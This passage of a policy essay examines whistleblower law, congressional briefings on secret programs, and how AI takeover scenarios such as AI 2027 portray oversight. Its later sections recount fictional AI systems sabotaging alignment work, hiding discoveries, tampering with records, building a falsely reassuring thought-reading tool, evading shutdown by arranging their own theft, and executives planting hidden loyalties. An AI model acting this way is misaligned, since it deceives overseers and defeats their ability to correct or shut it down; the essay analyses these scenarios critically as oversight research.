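The Espionage Act of 1917 makes it a crime to willfully disclose national defense information to someone not entitled to receive it, if the discloser has reason to believe the information could harm the United States or help another country. Each count carries up to ten years in prison. The law is older than the modern classification system and doesn't require the information to be classified, though classification makes the prosecution's case much easier. It makes no exception for disclosures in the public interest.

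Daniel Ellsberg tried to interest several members of Congress in the Pentagon Papers before he gave them to *The New York Times* in 1971. He faced up to 115 years in prison. He recalled that the judge at his trial would not let him tell the jury why he had copied the papers. The judge dismissed the case in 1973 because of government misconduct, including a break-in at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist, and not because the public had needed to know. Reality Winner, an NSA contractor who sent a news site one classified report on Russian hacking, was sentenced in 2018 to five years and three months in prison.

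A leak is the only option that lets uncleared experts examine the evidence before the committee acts, and it is how the public learns of the memo in AI 2027. It also exposes the evidence to every foreign intelligence service at the same time. The leaker has to judge the damage alone, perhaps with access to only one compartment, and may not know what else the document reveals. So even someone who thinks the law is too harsh might not want every researcher to decide for herself whether to leak.

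The same argument arose over unclassified secrets in June 2024, when thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, including Kokotajlo, published a letter asking for a "right to warn". They wanted companies to allow criticism about risks and to set up anonymous channels to their boards, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted protection for employees who published confidential information when such channels had failed or didn't exist. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI replied that this would in effect let safety staff disclose whatever they chose, which could be dangerous and could destroy the trust that had allowed them to discuss AI risks openly. His objection is much weaker against confidential reports to a regulator, which recent laws have concentrated on, than against public disclosures.

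### What protects an AI employee now

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, forbids developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting danger. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by escaping its developer's control. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the person who made the report each month on what they have done about it.

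SB 53's protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who comes across evidence of such a risk by chance may have to rely on older laws, which mostly protect reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 covers reports to California's attorney general, to federal authorities and to people within the company who can act on them, but not reports to newspapers. It also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity.

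Congress has not passed an equivalent. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with senators from both parties in May 2025, would ban employers from punishing people who report AI violations or security vulnerabilities. Grassley argues that restrictive severance and secrecy agreements deter employees from talking even to the government (Office of Senator Chuck Grassley, *Grassley Discusses AI Whistleblower Protection Act During A Starting Point Interview*, 2025). In one week, 22 groups wrote to the chair of the committee handling the bill to support it (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). The bill still appears to be in that committee. LegisLetter's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, lists no action after the bill's referral on May 15, 2025, and shows only one of the committee's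 23 members as a cosponsor.

### The day the evidence becomes classified

Suppose the researcher's test logs and her draft of the memo are unclassified on Monday. On Tuesday, an authorized official classifies both under the company's government contract. The model is just as dangerous, but she can now show the evidence to far fewer people.

| Person she wants to show | Monday | Tuesday |
| --- | --- | --- |
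| A manager who can investigate | SB 53 protects her if her job covers such risks | The manager needs a clearance and need-to-know |
| California's attorney general | SB 53 protects her on the same condition | Federal officials would first have to approve access |
| A federal inspector general | She can send it as an ordinary complaint | She must use a secure channel to cleared staff |
| Her own lawyer | She can usually ask for advice in confidence | The government must approve the lawyer's access |
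| A journalist | She risks her job and a lawsuit | She also risks prison |

If the member has no clearance, security staff will probably ask her to hand over her copies and sign a secrecy agreement. The Espionage Act applies to her even if she refuses to sign. California's SB 53 would remain in force, but the state's courts can't authorize her to reveal federal secrets. If the company then dismissed her because the government had refused her a clearance, she would have to prove retaliation even though no judge could examine why the government refused.

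If information she lawfully gave the attorney general is later classified, her disclosure generally doesn't become a crime, although federal officials may ask for the papers back. An employee who expects classification therefore has a reason to report early, perhaps before she has checked her results. A company or an agency that wanted to avoid outside scrutiny would have a reason to get the information classified quickly. The order's ban on classifying information to hide errors would apply, but officials could say that they were protecting the technical details in her logs.

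A member who disagrees would keep the right to challenge the classification marking internally, if she still had authorized access, and to speak about what remained unclassified. Like Bethe, she could publish a general argument, for instance that models sometimes recognize tests and that nobody should rely on a single test, but she could not add that she had seen this happen in the model the committee was about to keep running.

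## What legislators and courts are told

The member who voted to stop using the model might not need to take her objection outside the project if outsiders were already reviewing the decision. In the United States, those outsiders would normally be legislators, who control funding, and judges, who can stop unlawful conduct. In past secret programs, both have often known too little to review them effectively, even when officials had formally informed them.

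### Paying for the atomic bomb

During the Second World War, no statute specified which members of Congress the army should inform about the atomic bomb, so army leaders chose. The Manhattan Project had cost nearly $2 billion by the end of 1945. At first the army took the money from broad items in its budget, and the legislators who voted for those items did not know what they were funding. By early 1944 the sums were too large to hide easily. In February, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and two colleagues told three House leaders about the project, and in June they told a few senators. These legislators agreed to get the money approved without explaining its purpose to other members.

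Two legislators outside this group questioned the project. Senator Harry Truman, who led an investigation of waste in war spending, asked in 1943 about a huge plant in Washington State. Stimson telephoned and asked him to drop the matter, and he did. He learned the details only after he became President in April 1945. Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman, threatened in 1945 to challenge the spending. The War Department persuaded him to wait and then took him and four colleagues to see Oak Ridge.

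The few legislators who were told about the atomic bomb while it was being built are not known to have leaked anything, which is one of the better arguments for telling only a few. But officials asked them for money, not for their opinion on whether to use the bomb, and they had no scientists of their own to consult.

### The Gang of Eight

Written rules now set out what Congress must be told. They are strictest for covert action, which is activity meant to influence conditions abroad while hiding the US government's role. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the President to approve each covert action in a document called a finding, and normally to report the finding in writing to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the action begins.

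If the President decides that extraordinary circumstances make it essential to limit access, he may inform only the "Gang of Eight": the top Republican and Democrat in each chamber and on each intelligence committee. He may also include other congressional leaders.

The procedure for notifying only a few members of Congress grew out of the failed hostage rescue in Iran in 1980. Jimmy Carter didn't tell the intelligence committees about the mission in advance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, most members reportedly understood why, but Senator Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested that future presidents could tell a smaller group so that at least somebody in Congress would know. Congress created the procedure later that year.

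The President must give the eight a written reason for leaving out the full committees. Within 180 days he must either let all committee members see the finding or give the eight a new statement of reasons, which he can keep renewing. Since 2010 he has also had to tell the other committee members that a restricted finding exists and describe it in general terms. This makes the secret shallower, in Pozen's sense, because those members know there is something to ask about.

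A president who gives no advance notice at all must inform the full committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. In January 1986 Ronald Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and ordered officials not to tell Congress. Congress learned of the sales about ten months later, after a Lebanese magazine reported a secret American visit to Tehran. Congressional negotiators said in 1991 that "timely" meant within a few days. President George H. W. Bush said he expected to meet that deadline but claimed constitutional authority to wait longer.

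The eight can object to a covert action, but they can't veto it. They could also try to persuade the intelligence committees not to refill the CIA's contingency fund, though they would have to tell the committees why. The sponsors of the 1980 law expected the eight to decide when to tell the committees, under procedures the committees would write, but the committees do not appear to have written any.

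The statute does not forbid the eight members of Congress who receive these briefings from taking notes or bringing staff. But Representative Jane Harman complained in 2006 that, in practice, they could not take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss what they had heard with committee colleagues.

For sensitive intelligence work that is not covert action, agencies often brief only the four leaders of the intelligence committees, sometimes with their staff directors. This custom has no basis in statute or in the committees' rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023).

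| Activity | Who in Congress hears about it | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covert action | Both intelligence committees | Before it begins |
| Covert action with restricted notice | The Gang of Eight | Before it begins, with reasons renewed every 180 days |
| Other sensitive intelligence work | By custom, sometimes only four committee leaders | Varies |
| New Pentagon special access program | The armed services and appropriations committees | 30 days before it begins |

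The decision about the memo may not fit any of these rows. Running a company's model inside the United States is not covert action unless the government is using it secretly to influence events abroad. An intelligence agency that used the model would have a general duty to keep the intelligence committees informed. But the agency decides which activities to report and then has 14 days to send the notice, and the ten members would have voted by the end of that period. Traditional military activities are exempt from the covert action rules, and the Pentagon doesn't usually tell Congress about sensitive ones in advance.

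### Waived programs

The Pentagon must notify the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers before it starts a special access program. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* also requires annual reports that briefly describe each program and list its milestones and costs, although according to a note in the Code, this requirement ended in December 2021. The Secretary of Defense can withhold information from a report if including it would harm national security, but must then give it to the chair and the senior minority member of each committee.

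Officials call a program with this status "waived". Patell and Guest write that, under the Pentagon's policy, the committee's staff director and a designated security manager may also hear about it. The waiver doesn't cover the 30-day wait before a program begins, but a separate law lets the head of the agency that maintains American nuclear warheads waive that wait too (the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*).

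Patell and Guest suggest that the Pentagon bar waived status for any program derived from AI, or that Congress forbid that status for certain AI-derived weapons. They mainly want to reassure foreign governments that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They admit that announcing the change might also give the impression that such weapons were on the way.

A foreign government could read the new rule but would have trouble checking whether the Pentagon obeyed it. The domestic case is stronger, because the four committees have well over a hundred members and a waiver can limit the audience to eight legislators and a few staff. But informing more people wouldn't help much if they received only the usual facts. They could learn that the project existed and was over budget without learning of a warning that its model might be misaligned.

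A company employee may be able to fill this gap. Secrecy agreements for some intelligence work must leave the signer free to disclose information to Congress, according to the U.S. Code's *Reports relating to certain special access programs and similar programs*. The employee would still need a secure way to reach someone entitled to receive the information.

### Senator Rockefeller's letter

On July 17, 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a White House briefing on the NSA's warrantless surveillance. He had held the post since January, and his staff said this was his first briefing on the program (UPI, 2005). That day he wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand, presumably because he could not show the letter to a secretary.

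Rockefeller told Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney". Because he could not consult staff or counsel, he wrote, "I feel unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse, these activities", as Shrader quotes him in *Democrats say briefings on domestic wiretapping weren't approvals*. He added that the briefing had reminded him of Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search large databases for signs of terrorism. He kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure offices. According to EFF, a digital rights group, the reporter James Risen found no evidence that Cheney ever replied.

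It would probably have helped if the White House had let a Senate lawyer read the program's legal opinions. She might have found the same faults that Patrick Philbin was finding at the Justice Department that summer.

Rockefeller released the letter in December 2005, after newspapers revealed the program. President George W. Bush had just defended the program by saying that officials had briefed congressional leaders more than a dozen times (JURIST, *Democrats say they never approved NSA domestic spying program*, 2005). Senator Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chair, criticized Rockefeller, saying that senators have considerable power over the executive branch and that "feigning helplessness" is not part of it (The Washington Times, 2005).

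Cheney later said that when he asked congressional leaders at a meeting, they told him the program should continue and didn't need new legislation. He recalled that Rockefeller was there and did not object, and he thought Rockefeller had written the letter to protect himself (The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A ‘CYA’*). Several Democrats who attended a similar meeting in March 2004 have disputed that everyone agreed. Outsiders can't settle the matter because there are no shared minutes.

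The letter shows that Rockefeller already had doubts more than two years before the program became public. Roberts still had a point, because Rockefeller could have asked for another briefing or delayed bills that the White House wanted. Peter Hoekstra, a Republican who led the House committee, said he once complained to Bush about a policy and got it changed. But Hoekstra evidently knew what he wanted to change, while Rockefeller complained that he could not tell whether anything was wrong.

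Rockefeller also had a protection that no AI researcher has, because the Constitution shields members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in congressional proceedings. Senator Mike Gravel used this protection in 1971 to read parts of the Pentagon Papers into a subcommittee's record. Rockefeller could have described the NSA program on the Senate floor without going to prison, but the Senate could have expelled him, and he would have revealed the program to terrorists before finding out whether it was lawful.

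On March 7, 2006, even after full publicity, the committee rejected Rockefeller's proposal for a full review (Senator Rockefeller's office's *Vice Chairman Rockefeller's Reaction to Senate Intelligence Committee Action Today* (2006)). In a June 2006 letter to Cheney, Arlen Specter, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, complained that briefing the intelligence committees did not satisfy the duty to inform his own committee, which handles surveillance law. In January 2007, soon after Democrats took control of Congress, the White House said it would no longer intercept such communications without a court's approval (Los Angeles Times (2007)).

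### What the CIA said about interrogation

A briefing can be late or incomplete, and it can also be wrong. The CIA began using harsh interrogation techniques, including waterboarding, on suspected terrorists in August 2002. It told the leaders of the intelligence committees that September but did not brief most other members until four years later. *Rockefeller to Politico* (2009), a post on the blog emptywheel, quotes Senator Jay Rockefeller as saying that the full committees did not get a full briefing until the day Bush revealed the program to the public.

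The Senate Intelligence Committee's staff later checked the CIA's statements against its internal records, reviewing more than six million pages. In a summary published in December 2014, the committee concluded that the CIA had impeded oversight and repeatedly given Congress inaccurate information about how it treated detainees and what it learned from them. For instance, the CIA had said it held fewer than 100 people, but the staff counted at least 119. The staff examined 20 of the agency's most prominent claimed successes and found a fundamental error in each account.

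In its written reply, the CIA accepted that it had made serious mistakes in running the program and that some of its statements had been inaccurate. It denied systematically and intentionally misleading Congress, and maintained that the detainees had provided valuable intelligence. Critics objected that the Senate staff had interviewed none of the officials involved. The staff had relied on documents partly because a criminal investigation made interviews difficult.

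Documents can prove more easily that a number was wrong than that someone lied, so the study's findings on accuracy are stronger than any conclusion about intent. Legislators need accurate facts when they vote, whether or not anyone lied. The Senate staff spent years on the comparison, and none of the leaders briefed in 2002 could have made it from memory after an hour in a closed room.

Personal notes can help legislators check an agency's account of what it told them. In 2009 the CIA listed four dates on which it said it had briefed Bob Graham, a former chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, about interrogation. Graham, who recorded his daily activities in notebooks, checked them and found only one such briefing. The agency conceded that the other three dates were wrong. Without the notebooks, the CIA's list might have become the accepted record.

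### Why courts seldom fill the gap

A judge can order the government to produce evidence, which few individual legislators can do, but someone must first bring a case the court will hear. The person suing must have standing, which means showing a concrete injury of her own that the defendant caused and the court could remedy.

Secrecy makes it hard for people to prove that a surveillance program has affected them. In August 2006 a federal judge in Detroit ruled that the NSA's surveillance program was unlawful. An appeals court threw the case out the next year because the lawyers, journalists and scholars who had sued could not show that the agency had intercepted their calls, since the government refused to say whether it had.

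The government based its refusal on the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence if disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* in 1953. The widows of three civilians who had died in a military plane crash wanted the accident report. The Air Force said the flight had tested secret equipment, and the Court accepted the claim without reading the report. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little about the equipment. The families tried to reopen the case, but an appeals court found in 2005 that the Air Force had not committed fraud, partly because details about the aircraft itself might have been sensitive at the time.

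The government accidentally gave lawyers for Al-Haramain, an Islamic charity, a classified document that apparently recorded NSA surveillance of the charity. An appeals court ruled in 2007 that the charity could not use the document or its lawyers' memory of it in its lawsuit. The charity later won in a lower court using public evidence, but lost on appeal because Congress had not clearly allowed such a suit for damages against the government.

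A leak can give plaintiffs the evidence they need to show standing. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed an order to collect the phone records of Verizon's customers. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled in its case that Congress had never authorized the collection.

Courts can handle secrets when Congress gives them a procedure. Senator Arlen Specter reminded Vice President Dick Cheney that the court that approves intelligence wiretaps had a good record of keeping secrets. But that court deals with surveillance and usually hears only the government's side.

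No comparable court reviews decisions about AI models. If a citizen somehow learned of the memo and sued, the government could argue that she faced the same risk as everyone else and had no injury of her own. She would also need to name a law the committee was breaking, and it may not be illegal to keep using a model that might be misaligned.

### Deeks's double black box

AI adds a difficulty that Rockefeller did not face. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, uses the term "outer black box" for the secrecy that keeps legislators, courts and the public from seeing how the government makes national security decisions. The AI system is the inner black box, because even its users may not understand how it reached a result.

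Secrecy and the difficulty of explaining a model's output make each other worse. If an analyst recommends a target, a legislator with access can ask her why. If a model recommends it, the briefing official may be able to say only that the model usually does well on tests. The legislator would then need an engineer even more than Rockefeller needed a lawyer, and the secrecy rules may keep the engineer out. Removing only one obstacle may not help much. A senator could receive every log without knowing how to read them, and an outside researcher who could read them would not have access.

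The inner box may be easier to examine than the metaphor suggests. A reviewer can ask a model the same question a thousand times, changing one detail at a time, which nobody can do with a general. If the agency keeps proper records, the reviewer can see exactly what information the model received. These methods wouldn't reveal every hidden goal, since a misaligned model might behave well whenever it recognized a test. But they would give the reviewer more evidence than investigators usually have when they question an official about a decision from years ago.

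AI companies are now offering to help legislators and other reviewers examine AI systems. In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), OpenAI promises government oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products. The company argues that small teams cannot manually review systems that work at machine speed, and it plans tools that would let authorized reviewers trace how AI affected a decision. It says reviewers would keep control of the evidence and findings. This safeguard is useful, but a committee would still need advice from outside OpenAI before relying on the company's tools to examine its model.

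### Leaks and speed

Officials defend narrow notice mainly by citing the risk of leaks, and Congress does leak. In 1976 someone gave the journalist Daniel Schorr a report on the intelligence agencies that the House had voted not to publish. In 1987 Senator Patrick Leahy gave up his seat on the Intelligence Committee after letting a reporter read an unreleased draft report. The committee's longtime head of security, James Wolfe, admitted in 2018 that he had lied to the FBI about his contacts with reporters.

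Executive branch officials leak too, and those who know a secret usually far outnumber the legislators who do. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, later said he was one of the newspaper's sources on the NSA program. No public evidence links that leak to the legislators the White House had briefed.

About 85 people attended the NSA director's first large briefing on the program. If each had a 1 percent chance of leaking, the figure invented earlier, the chance that at least one would leak was about 57 percent. Adding a lawyer and an engineer to advise Rockefeller would have raised it to 58 percent, and only slightly higher if each adviser were twice as likely to leak as the others. Adding all of the roughly 40 members of both intelligence committees would have raised it to 72 percent. The fear of leaks is therefore a fair reason to tell fewer legislators, but a poor reason to deny expert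 help to the few who are told.

The argument from speed is weaker. The President does not need Congress's consent for a covert action, so giving notice can take as little as a few phone calls. Carter had months to tell somebody about the rescue. An emergency might explain hurried briefings when the NSA program began, but not why Rockefeller still had no lawyer to consult in July 2003, nearly two years later.

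The ten-member committee would have a better excuse because it would have only a few days before its vote. An official could still tell eight legislators in an afternoon that researchers had questioned the model's safety. The legislators would need an engineer who already had a clearance to judge whether the researchers were right.

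## How AI takeover scenarios depict secret oversight, compared with the record

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known fictional account of a secret AI project, legislators also learn about the danger late. The scenario describes month by month how OpenBrain, an invented American company, hands most of its research to AI systems that turn out to be misaligned. The story splits into two endings when a committee votes on whether to keep using the most capable system. A scenario shows only what its writers find plausible, so it isn't evidence of what would happen, but this one is detailed enough to compare with what real secret programs did.

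### The silo and the memo

By January 2027 in the story, OpenBrain has a model called Agent-2 that triples the pace of its work on algorithms. The safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped, and the company keeps it for internal use. Only an "elite silo" knows everything Agent-2 can do. The silo includes 200 OpenBrain employees, 140 of whom work on making models more capable and 10 on alignment, and 50 officials from the White House, the Defense and Energy Departments, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the government's AI safety institute.

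Kokotajlo and colleagues include no legislators or judges in the silo. In a note, they explain that OpenBrain keeps the executive branch informed because only that branch can still stop the company. They think Congress and the courts would be too slow, too divided or deferential, and too poorly informed to do so.

In the scenario AI 2027, several people in OpenBrain's project are spying for China, which steals the Agent-2 model in February. By May, OpenBrain's contract with the Defense Department requires everyone working on its models to get a security clearance within two months. Officials speed up the process, and most employees get theirs in time. Some employees lose their roles or their jobs, including foreigners, people with suspect political views, and people sympathetic to AI safety, who might become whistleblowers. One spy, who isn't a Chinese citizen, gets through and keeps working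 until the government wiretaps employees in August.

Britain's AI testing institute knows nothing about the new models. OpenBrain had promised to share its models with the institute before deployment, but it had defined deployment as use outside the company, so the promise didn't cover a model that only its own staff used. In August the White House gives Britain and other close intelligence allies limited access to a newer model, Agent-3, to win their goodwill.

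In the scenario AI 2027, Agent-4 arrives in September and is better than any human at AI research. Agent-3, which helps to test it, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks, as if they had been using part of their ability to sabotage that work. Probes, tools that look for patterns in a model's internal activity, suggest that Agent-4 thinks about deception and AI takeover even when its task has nothing to do with them. Either finding could be a quirk. The alignment researchers circulate a memo about both, and the safety team asks the company's leaders to stop using Agent-4 until the team has done more tests. The leaders are interested but keep Agent-4 running, because they consider the evidence circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

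In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to *The New York Times*. Congress subpoenas officials, executives and members of the alignment team. Allied governments are furious to discover that they had seen only obsolete models.

### Six votes to four, twice

The White House then expands OpenBrain's contract to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government employees, and announces that it has brought the company under control. The White House acts partly because of the leak and partly because it was already nervous about the speed of progress and OpenBrain's growing power.

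The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up the American lead. OpenBrain's chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests more safety training and better monitoring, which would let the company continue at almost full speed.

In the race ending of AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4. The scenario gives no reason alongside the vote, but its summary mentions a possible motive, which is that the decision-makers stand to lose a lot of power if they slow the research down. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear without solving the problem. In 2030 AI systems kill almost everyone.

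In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to slow down and reassess, because of "immense public pressure" and its members' own fears of misalignment. If the same ten people vote in both endings, at least two must switch sides. The leak and the public anger happen before the endings split, so in the story publicity makes a slowdown possible but can't by itself explain why the votes differ.

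After the slowdown vote, OpenBrain leaves Agent-4 running but cuts off the shared memory that lets its half a million copies coordinate. It then quickly vets several dozen outside alignment researchers and brings them into the project, where only about ten people had at least a year's experience of this problem. This increases the available expertise fivefold. The enlarged team isolates copies of Agent-4 from different weeks and questions them about the same research. Their answers contradict one another, and the team works out that Agent-4 has been hiding discoveries it could use to make its successor loyal to itself. This persuades the company's leaders to shut Agent-4 down.

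The committee in *AI 2027* is only partly secret, since the public knows about both it and the memo before it votes. In Pozen's terms, its deliberations are a fairly shallow secret, because legislators know what to ask about even if they haven't seen the test results. If no outsider had heard of the memo, the committee's ten members would be more like OpenBrain's leaders in September, who discussed the same warning in private and left the model running.

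The race ending also depicts concealment by the AI itself, which has no equivalent in the historical cases. Agent-4's successor, Agent-5, works out what evidence would make the committee stop and ensures that none appears. It builds a tool that supposedly reads a model's thoughts, and the tool gives accurate results in every test but falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. Some copies of Agent-5 handle classified material on separate, extra-secure computers, but they have hidden ways to pass valuable secrets to the rest, so the compartments restrict only the officials who are supposed to oversee the AI.

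### How much the authors claim

The online version of *AI 2027* says that it aims for predictive accuracy and isn't a recommendation. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but it calls its task "impossible" and its forecast much less certain after 2026. At publication, its writers considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though their median estimates were somewhat later. When the committee meets in the scenario, they compare their guesses to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They also think it very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4 scheming, in which case there would be no memo to leak.

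Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, by repeatedly asking what would happen next. For the slowdown ending, they instead asked what would be most likely to leave humans in control from the same starting point. The arrival of outside researchers is therefore part of an attempt to find a way to a good outcome, not a prediction of what a government would normally do. In his essay on secret AGI projects, Kokotajlo expects the White House to bring in few outside experts. He and his colleagues think the committee is right to slow down, but they don't endorse many of the other choices in either ending.

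One published criticism of the slowdown ending is that Agent-4 accepts its shutdown too easily. The criticism appears in a later scenario about competing AI systems, written in a training program for AI safety researchers with help from the AI Futures Project. In that scenario, Agent-4 expects that its developers may catch it, so it secretly helps Chinese hackers steal a copy of it before the shutdown order. If a real model could do this, a committee might rightly order a shutdown after a copy had already been stolen.

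AI 2027 acknowledges another weakness, the committee's power. By the end of the slowdown branch, the committee consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President, and has a superintelligent AI system that serves its goals. The summary calls this a "takeover" by the committee, but adds that the world is lucky, because most of what the members do with their power turns out well. Every member can read the logs of the other members' conversations with the AI, and only the full committee can approve changes to the document that sets its goals. These rules protect members from one another but give the public no way to check what they jointly decide.

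### Who is told in other scenarios

In Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page work he self-published in June 2024 (Fortune, 2025), the government takes charge much more directly. In *IV. The Project*, he predicts a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, with the endgame "somewhere in a SCIF", a secure facility for compartmented information. He imagines a core team of a few hundred researchers moving to a secure location. Outsiders might well know the project existed, since it would need enormous funding and computing power, but they wouldn't know what was happening inside.

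Aschenbrenner is fairly confident that existing institutions could control such a project. The blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* quotes his argument that "American checks and balances have held for over 200 years". That is a reasonable point about American institutions in general, but it is less reassuring about a program inside a secure facility. Senator Rockefeller held a position meant to check secret programs, yet he couldn't evaluate the NSA's surveillance without a lawyer or an engineer.

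In the later scenario about competing AI systems, far more people see the evidence. Three American companies are within about a month of one another, and after the memo leaks, the President orders two of them to have their best models test each other under Energy Department supervision. The government publishes a redacted report and gives the full version to the White House and selected congressional committees. Human scientists find the results ambiguous, partly because Agent-4 has tampered with its records and cast suspicion on the other model. The White House decides to shut Agent-4 down anyway, because it is more likely than not to be misaligned.

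A rival company would make a useful reviewer because its staff would have the necessary expertise and might not share OpenBrain's blind spots, although they would also benefit commercially if OpenBrain lost its best model. Secrecy in the scenario becomes much tighter later, when only the highest levels of the US government learn that the AI systems have agreed to divide most of outer space among themselves.

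The AI Futures Project has also published a scenario in which a company's chief executive quietly takes power with the help of AI. It assumes that developers can give AI systems the goals they want, but that other people can't easily find out what those goals are. *AI 2027* describes a similar method, though no one in the scenario uses it. A few executives and security staff could secretly change a model's instructions so that it obeyed them while appearing to serve the company and the government. They would have to hide the change from colleagues with full clearances as well as from outsiders, and the oversight committee would be one of the groups they had to deceive.

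Kokotajlo and colleagues give several reasons why nobody tries this in the slowdown ending. The would-be plotters worry that their allies will back out or that the AI will betray them, and they would have to fool the alignment team. OpenBrain has also switched to a model that reasons in readable English, which makes a hidden loyalty much easier to spot. Most of these obstacles depend on other people being able to examine the model. If fewer people could examine it, the project's own leaders could take over more easily, even if the project were better protected against foreign spies.

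### What the record supports

These ratings compare the main features of *AI 2027* with the American rules and historical cases. They don't estimate how likely each event is.

| Feature of the story | Rating |
| --- | --- |
| A small group of staff and officials knows, and legislators don't | Well supported |
| Spies get past the security measures | Well supported |
| Most staff get clearances within two months | Possible |
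| Foreign researchers lose access | Well supported |
| People sympathetic to AI safety lose access | Possible |
| A company keeps a testing institute out through its definition of deployment | Possible |
| Warning signs look harmless until someone combines them | Well supported |
| A leak leads to more oversight | Well supported |
| The leak comes in time to affect the decision | Possible |
| Several dozen outsiders join within weeks | Doubtful |

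OpenBrain's silo closely resembles the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies penetrated while most of Congress knew nothing about it. The silo is also large enough that a leak would be unsurprising. If each of its 250 members had a 1 percent chance of leaking, the figure invented for earlier examples, the chance of at least one leak would be 92 percent.

The clearance deadline would be very hard to meet through normal channels, because Top Secret clearances have recently taken about eight months on average. Interim clearances or a presidential waiver would be faster, but OpenBrain already had about 3,000 employees a year before the deadline, and the White House would know nothing about many of them.

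Citizenship rules would exclude many foreign researchers even if nobody doubted their honesty. Removing people who worry about AI safety would take more deliberate effort, because no clearance guideline treats that concern as a reason for refusal. The record on dissent is mixed, since Oppenheimer lost his clearance but Bethe and Garwin kept theirs.

Officials would plausibly take a few researchers off the access list if they expected them to leak. There is less precedent for excluding everyone with a particular view of a technology. In the 1950s the government treated Communist sympathies as grounds for suspicion, but these suggested loyalty to a rival state. The exclusions in *AI 2027* are only partial, since some of the remaining alignment researchers write the memo.

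The definition of deployment uses a loophole that already exists in American policy. The voluntary framework of June 2026 also applies only when a release is planned, so a model that stayed inside the company might never be covered. California's SB 53 partly closes this gap by requiring the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. None of the cases described so far shows a company using such a definition to withhold information from a testing institute, so this feature remains only a possibility.

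The scattered warning signs are among the story's most realistic features. As in the earlier calculation, several signs that look weak separately can add up to strong evidence. But OpenBrain's researchers have an easier job than people in many real programs, because the same small team learns about both the noise experiment and the probes. If each finding had stayed in its own compartment, there might have been no memo.

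The leaders also have reason to doubt the evidence. In the online version, Agent-3 is in charge of testing Agent-4 and isn't very careful to give humans an accurate picture. The probes also produce false alarms, and OpenBrain can't rule out that all their warnings are false. Both signs could therefore come from a single fault in the testing, and a committee could check for such a fault by ordering a new test that didn't rely on Agent-3.

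Leaks have often led to scrutiny, but rarely as quickly as in *AI 2027*. Reagan's arms sales to Iran stayed hidden from Congress for about ten months, and the NSA's warrantless surveillance stayed out of the newspapers for about four years. The closest example of a timely leak came about ten weeks before Truman decided whether to build the hydrogen bomb, but he responded by forbidding the government's advisers to discuss the bomb publicly. A committee might do the same after a leak, even while legislators demanded access.

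The least believable feature is how quickly outsiders arrive. The Iran rescue and the NSA's surveillance program both excluded even a few extra reviewers. OpenBrain would also be recruiting from the field whose sympathizers it had pushed out five months earlier. If the earlier rough estimate of citizenship among top AI researchers applied to the forty newcomers, about a dozen would be ineligible for a Top Secret clearance.

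The leak makes this somewhat more plausible in the story than it would be for a wholly secret committee. Once newspapers have published the central warning, the government has less to hide and needs to convince the public that someone independent is checking. If nobody outside knew about the memo, officials would have no such incentive and would see each new reader mainly as another security risk.

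A committee might need fewer than forty outsiders to check the warning. With the figures invented earlier for reviewers and their blind spots, OpenBrain's ten experienced alignment researchers would miss a serious flaw 38 percent of the time. With ten outsiders who didn't share the blind spot, the chance would fall to 4 percent, and with forty, to well below 0.1 percent.

Most of the improvement comes from the first ten outsiders. If each person had the same 1 percent chance of leaking, adding ten people to a silo of 250 would raise the chance of a leak only from about 92 to 93 percent. The other thirty would be more useful for designing a safer replacement, which takes OpenBrain months. A committee with only a few days would still struggle to find and clear ten suitable people, unless it had chosen them before the memo arrived.

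## Ways to have secret work reviewed

A committee that wants outside experts within days has to choose and clear them well in advance. The US government has done this with physicists since 1960. It has also tried court-appointed advisers, inspectors and oversight boards. AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators work in their offices. Some reformers would go further and publish almost everything.

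### Physicists with clearances

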